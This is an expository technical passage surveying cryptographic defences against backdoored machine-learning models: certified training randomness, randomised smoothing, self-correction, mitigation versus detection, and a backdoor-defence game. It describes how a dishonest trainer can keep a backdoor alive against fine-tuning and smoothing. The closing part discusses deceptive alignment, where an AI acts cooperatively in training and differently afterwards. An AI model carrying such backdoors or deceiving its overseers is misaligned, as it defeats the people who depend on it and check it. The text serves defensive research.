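Snoogle can plant the white-box backdoors of 2022 by tampering with only the random numbers, so the bank has to certify the randomness as well as the code and the data. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this. The bank can supply the random numbers, Snoogle can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided at least one server is honest.

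A simple joint protocol needs only the bank and Snoogle. Snoogle commits to a string a, which the bank can't read yet and Snoogle can't change later. The bank replies with a random string b, Snoogle reveals a, and the training uses a ⊕ b as its randomness. Since b is uniformly random and independent of a, a ⊕ b is uniformly random too, whatever Snoogle chose. The first-layer weights then have the honest distribution. In the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues, honest matrices also have vectors that would work as a key, but Snoogle would have to search for one, as anyone else would.

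Proving that the training was honest takes considerably more work than the training itself. The bank must also fix the procedure and the data in advance. This suits a customer who only rents computing power, but a bank that hired Snoogle for its expertise may have no procedure to prescribe. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, describes a version for private training data, in which the two parties train the model jointly without showing each other their inputs. The notes point out that no such protocol stops a participant from supplying false data.

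### Further training

After delivery, the bank could try to disrupt the backdoor by running a few steps of gradient descent on its own data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can make this fail. They convert any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent with any loss function. The new network has one more layer and is larger by at most a constant factor.

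The conversion builds error correction into the weights, so that changing any single weight does not change the output. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to each weight separately. Because none of these changes has an effect, the gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change the weights.

A bank that can read the weights would notice that training has no effect, which is very unusual for an honestly trained network. The method therefore suits the signature backdoor, which such a bank could find anyway.

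### Averaging over noisy inputs

The bank can also leave the weights alone and change how it uses the model. In randomised smoothing, it adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The smoothed model is

h̃(x) = E[h(x + t)],

where t has d independent bell-curve entries with standard deviation σ. They prove that for any two inputs x and x',

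|h̃(x) − h̃(x')| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x'‖.

The published proof contains a mistaken inequality, but total variation distance gives a short proof of a slightly stronger bound. The noisy copies of x and x' follow two bell curves whose total variation distance is at most about 0.4 × ‖x − x'‖/σ. The averages of a function with values between −1 and 1 over the two curves differ by at most twice this distance, or 0.8 × ‖x − x'‖/σ. The proof works for any h, including a model that Snoogle designed. If a trigger changes the input by much less than σ, it hardly affects the smoothed output.

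Keeping the model accurate requires assumptions about the true function f*. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that f* changes by at most L × ‖x − x'‖ between any two inputs x and x', and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over a region of finite volume. The average error then grows by at most 2Lσ√d, because a noise vector with d entries has length about σ√d. Their proof sets f* to 0 outside the region, so f* must also approach 0 gradually at the edge.

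These bounds make it hard to guarantee accuracy and protection together. Suppose every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, as for scaled pixel values. No two inputs are more than √d apart, so a function that takes both −1 and 1 as values has L of at least 2/√d, and the accuracy bound allows an extra error of at least 4σ. To keep this extra error to at most 0.1, the bank needs σ ≤ 0.025. Even the stronger stability bound then guarantees an output change below ¼ only for input changes below about 0.008. A signature backdoor that alters the lowest bits of 513 pixel values changes the input by up to √513/255, or about 0.09.

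Goldwasser and colleagues give an example in which the attacker must flip on the order of √d input bits to affect the smoothed model much. However, the example assumes a Lipschitz constant of L = d^(−3/4). With a million binary coordinates, a function with this constant varies by at most about 0.03 over all possible inputs, so there is almost nothing to learn.

Real models may tolerate much more noise than the theorem allows, since the accuracy bound assumes that the noise always moves the input in the direction in which f* changes fastest. The stability bound needs no assumption about f*, so the bank can smooth the model and measure its accuracy on test data. Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments by Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter in which smoothed networks remained accurate. The number of queries per decision doesn't depend on d, but it is substantial. Estimating the average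 to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,060 queries by Hoeffding's inequality.

For classifiers, Cohen and colleagues use a majority vote over the noisy copies. As Alam and Saalmann explain, if the winning label has probability p under the noise, the vote gives the same label for every input within

R = σ × Φ^(−1)(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For p = 0.99 this radius is 2.33σ, but for p = 0.6 it is only 0.25σ. More noise increases σ but usually lowers p, so the radius eventually shrinks.

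To choose σ, the bank has to know roughly how much the trigger can change an input. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use larger changes. It can also store the signature in an error-correcting code, as robust watermarks do, so that the signature survives the noise.

Smoothing also gives nearby inputs similar answers without making those answers correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use the example of a tax authority that buys a fraud detector from a company called Eve. Eve could put a favoured taxpayer on a secret whitelist by changing the model's answers throughout a ball around that person's tax return. Averaging the answers within the ball would still give the wrong answer. If the data fill a ball in 100 dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the radius contains only 10^(−100) of the volume, so the change would barely affect accuracy on random returns.

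### Self-correction

To get past the whitelist, the tax authority has to query the model far from the suspicious input. This works if the true function has enough structure to link distant inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues use an idea from the 1980s for correcting programs that are right on most inputs.

Take a linear function modulo a prime p, which satisfies f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). Suppose the model M is right on 99% of inputs and Eve chose the other 1%. To find f(x*), the authority draws a uniformly random r and computes

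M(x* + r) − M(r).

Each of the two queries is uniformly random on its own, so with probability at least 98% M answers both correctly, even if M(x*) is wrong. The authority repeats this with new values of r and takes the most common result. To change that result, Eve would have to corrupt M's answers on a large share of inputs, which a simple accuracy test would reveal.

Real-valued inputs are harder to handle because they don't wrap around. If the inputs fill a bounded convex region of n-dimensional space, x* + r may lie outside it. Even if the point lies inside, it may be more likely to fall in some places than in others, and Eve could corrupt the model there. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two points on a line through x* in such a way that each point, considered separately, is uniform over the whole region:

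1. Draw a random point x from the region and extend the line from x* through x to the region's edge.
2. Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and let x' be the point a fraction u^(1/n) of the way from x* to the edge.
3. Query M on x and x', draw the straight line through the two answers, and read off its value at x*.

The exponent 1/n is necessary because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies near its edge. In a 100-dimensional ball, a random point is within half the radius of the centre with probability 2^(−100). If x' were uniform along the line, it would land there half the time, and Eve could corrupt the centre without much affecting the model's accuracy.

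Suppose the two points lie 99% and 97% of the way from x* to the edge, and M returns 12.97 and 12.91. The line through these values has slope 3, so its value at x* is 12.97 − 3 × 0.99 = 10. If M instead returns 12.971 for the first point, the estimate falls to about 9.95. The error of 0.001 grows to about 0.05 because the two points are close together and far from x*.

In general, the error grows by a factor of order n. The theorem therefore assumes that M is within δ/(20n) of a linear function on all but a small fraction of inputs, and it guarantees an answer within δ. With the constant 20, an estimate is within δ with probability about 90% if both of its queries land on good inputs. The median of 100 independent estimates is then off by more than δ with probability below 10^(−12), even if 1% of M's answers are arbitrary.

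This guarantee holds for every x*, including one that Eve picks. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define security by comparison with a "canonical" clean model that doesn't depend on M. The defence is secure if its output is within δ of the clean model's, though Eve can still choose where in that range the output falls. If the tax authority audits everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, Eve can decide the cases within δ of it. When the true labels contain only harmless random noise, a more elaborate method removes any systematic bias and reduces the error growth from order n to order n^0.9.

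The guarantee depends on the true function being close to linear and the inputs being uniform over a known region. The defender has to know both in advance, though a few labelled examples are enough to test M's accuracy. The method also saves only a modest number of labelled examples compared with training a new model. It needs them only for the accuracy test, and its number of queries doesn't depend on n, while fitting a new linear model takes on the order of n labelled examples. A tax authority with 1,000 input features and plenty of audited returns could probably train its own.

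The same idea works for polynomials. Alam and Saalmann describe the version modulo a prime, where a polynomial of degree k in many variables becomes one of degree k in a single variable on any line. The defender queries M at k + 1 points on a random line through x* and interpolates. If M is wrong on at most 1/(3(k + 1)) of inputs, all the answers are correct with probability at least ⅔. Over the real numbers, the error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. For n = 100 and k = 3, this is about 7 × 10^8, ignoring constants, so M would have to be extremely accurate.

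Another method in the 2024 paper produces an entire clean model. It applies when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the true function is close to a weighted sum of a few parities, each with a substantial weight. A parity depends only on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Shallow decision trees are an example of such functions. The defender queries M to find the important parities, which Eve can't hide because M is accurate. The defender then estimates their weights from its own labelled examples, so M has no influence on the weights. The total variation distance between the result and the clean model's distribution is negligible.

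Most models that people buy have no known structure of this kind. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful form of this structure.

### Correcting an answer or raising an alarm

Self-correction gives an answer without deciding whether the input was an attack. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask whether this is easier than recognising the attack. Their protocol is essentially the one for adversarial defences in the previous section, where the defender trains a model f and the attacker replies with a batch of inputs. The defender can respond in one of two ways:

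- Detection: the defender raises an alarm if f errs on too much of the batch.
- Mitigation: the defender gives its own answers, which may differ from f's, and raises an alarm if it can't answer well.

In both cases, ordinary batches should rarely cause an alarm.

For classification, where every input has one correct label, a task has a defence by detection exactly when it has a defence by mitigation. A detector becomes a mitigator if it returns f's labels along with its alarm. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender compares the mitigator's labels with f's and raises the alarm if they differ on more than a fraction 4ε of the batch. On ordinary batches, each set of labels is usually wrong on at most 2ε of the inputs, so the two sets differ on at most 4ε. If f errs on more than 7ε of an attack batch and the labels differ on at most 4ε, the mitigator errs on more than 3ε, which its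 guarantee makes unlikely without an alarm.

This comparison fails for text generation and other tasks with many correct answers, because two good answers to the same prompt usually differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task that has a defence by mitigation but provably none by detection. Each training example contains a new digital signature on the same message. An input of level k contains a short proof that at least k different signatures were used to make it, and a correct answer must contain a similar proof, with a level of at least k + √k, rounded down. Nobody can forge signatures, so reaching level k takes about k examples.

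Suppose f is trained on 10,000 examples and, ignoring constants, can answer inputs up to level 10,000. Its answers can be used as new inputs, and the hardest of them have level 10,100. The attacker starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds f's answers back into f. After about 200 rounds, this produces an input of level 10,100, which f can't answer. The mitigator can answer it after drawing a few hundred fresh examples, because the attacker can't reach a much higher level.

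A detector would have to detect that the input is too hard for f. But half of the task's ordinary inputs are encryptions, so the attacker can hide the hard input by encrypting it, as in the circle task. Since the encryption is fully homomorphic, the mitigator can still answer. f could be better at encrypted inputs than at readable ones, so the attacker must also ensure that f fails on the encrypted input. For this, Gluch and Goldwasser use an encryption scheme that allows partial decryption.

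In the theorem, training uses K examples, mitigation uses on the order of √K more, and the attacker has far fewer than K. The defender could also draw the extra examples during training, as long as they stay secret from the attacker. Detection fails even if the detector has polynomially many examples and the attacker has only a constant number. The result assumes identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, short, non-interactive and publicly verifiable zero-knowledge proofs, and strongly unforgeable signatures.

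Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer and note that the equivalence for classification may not hold when the trainer plants a backdoor. Where self-correction works, the bank can still compare the corrected score for an application with M's own score. If the two differ by much more than δ, M's score is suspect. The bank can check a single application this way without being able to recognise backdoored models in general.

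### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*, study how well a defender can recognise trigger inputs when the attacker controls the model. The game uses a class F of functions that map each input to 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D over inputs and a clean function f from F.
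2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F that gives a different answer from f on x* but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. With probability ½ each, the defender receives either f and a random input from D, or f* and x*. It must say which.

The defender gets the complete description of the function and can draw random inputs from D. If the attacker can't find a suitable f*, the attacker loses the rounds in which the defender would have received f*.

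The trigger must be drawn at random after the attacker chooses f. Otherwise, the attacker could remove an existing backdoor instead of adding one. Suppose every function in F outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who sees the trigger x* in advance can choose f to output 1 only on x* and f* to output 1 only on some other random input. Either way, the defender receives a function that outputs 1 on one random input, along with another random input on which the function almost always outputs 0, so it can do no better than guess.

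### The VC-dimension criterion

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best probability of winning is max(½, 1 − Θ(dε)), where d is the VC dimension of F and Θ hides constant factors. This probability approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. A defender can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defender can guarantee more than the larger of ½ and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−6), the best guarantee lies between 98.5% and 99.95%. For the same d and ε = 10^(−3), the defender can do barely better than guess.

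The defender wins by predicting the clean function's answer and comparing it with the answer of the function it received. It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by the received function. With probability at least 80%, the attacker changed none of these labels. A learning algorithm then uses these samples to predict the label of the suspicious input, with an error rate of at most about 5dε. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the function's answer.

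If ε is larger, the attacker can use a set of d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random, then flips only the label of x*. The flipped labelling is as likely as the original, so the defender can't tell that a label was flipped.

The defender must know the class F, have access to D, and know that ε is small compared with 1/d. The defense also relies on the trigger being random, so the game fits a backdoor for one randomly chosen taxpayer better than it fits Snoogle's service, whose triggers contain signatures and would almost never occur in ordinary data. In Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' setting, by contrast, nature chooses the distribution and the attacker chooses the input.

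### Defenders with limited time

The prediction algorithm behind the VC criterion takes exponential time. But if an efficient algorithm can learn F from labelled examples, the same strategy runs in polynomial time, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

The converse is false, at least if programs may query a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn. Any two of them differ on about half of the inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that is close to f. They also add functions with one exception. These give the attacker a suitable f*, but the defender can read the exception in the function's description.

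Decision trees are a more natural example of a class where defence is faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to reject inputs that reach a very deep leaf. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves, no path checks the same bit twice, and the defender rejects inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more. A random input reaches any given leaf this deep with probability at most 2^(−17), so the defender rejects fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

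To see why this catches triggers, suppose that x* reaches a leaf of depth at most 16 in both f and f*. Then at least a 2^(−32) fraction of all inputs reach the same two leaves, and f and f* disagree on all of them. This is impossible if ε is smaller than 2^(−32), so at least one of the leaves must be deeper than 16. The leaf in f is rarely that deep, because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, so the deep leaf is usually in f*. The defender needs no labelled examples, and the check takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

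For general circuits of polynomial size, efficient defence is impossible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function with a punctured key. Someone holding this key can compute the function at every input except one, and the value there still looks random to them. In the tree construction from the first section, the punctured key consists of the strings at the siblings of the nodes on the path to that input.

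The attacker lets f be an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. After seeing x*, the attacker builds f* from a key punctured at x*, stores the opposite of f(x*) as the answer there, and obfuscates the result. A hybrid argument shows that the defender can't tell the two cases apart:

1. The input that comes with f can be x* itself, since x* is a random input too.
2. Replace f with an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x*. It computes the same function, so the obfuscator hides the change.
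3. Flip the stored answer. To someone with only the punctured key, the correct answer looks like a random bit, so the flipped one does too.

The functions differ on only one of 2^n inputs, and the VC dimension of these circuits is polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited time would win almost every round.

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively during training but not when it sees signs that training is over. In deceptive alignment, no attacker has to cope with a random trigger. A defence that relies on learning is also less convincing, because a similar learning process produced the deceptive model. They have more hope for "mechanistic" defences, which examine how a model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth check does. But simple versions can fail. Thomas Read found a Boolean formula with a backdoor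 on a single input in which every gate receives each combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger.

Someone looking for deceptive alignment may have records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game does not see. In the obfuscation example, a defender with the original key could defeat the attacker by computing the clean answer and comparing it with the function's output. Christiano and colleagues suggest studying games in which the defender learns more about how the function was made.
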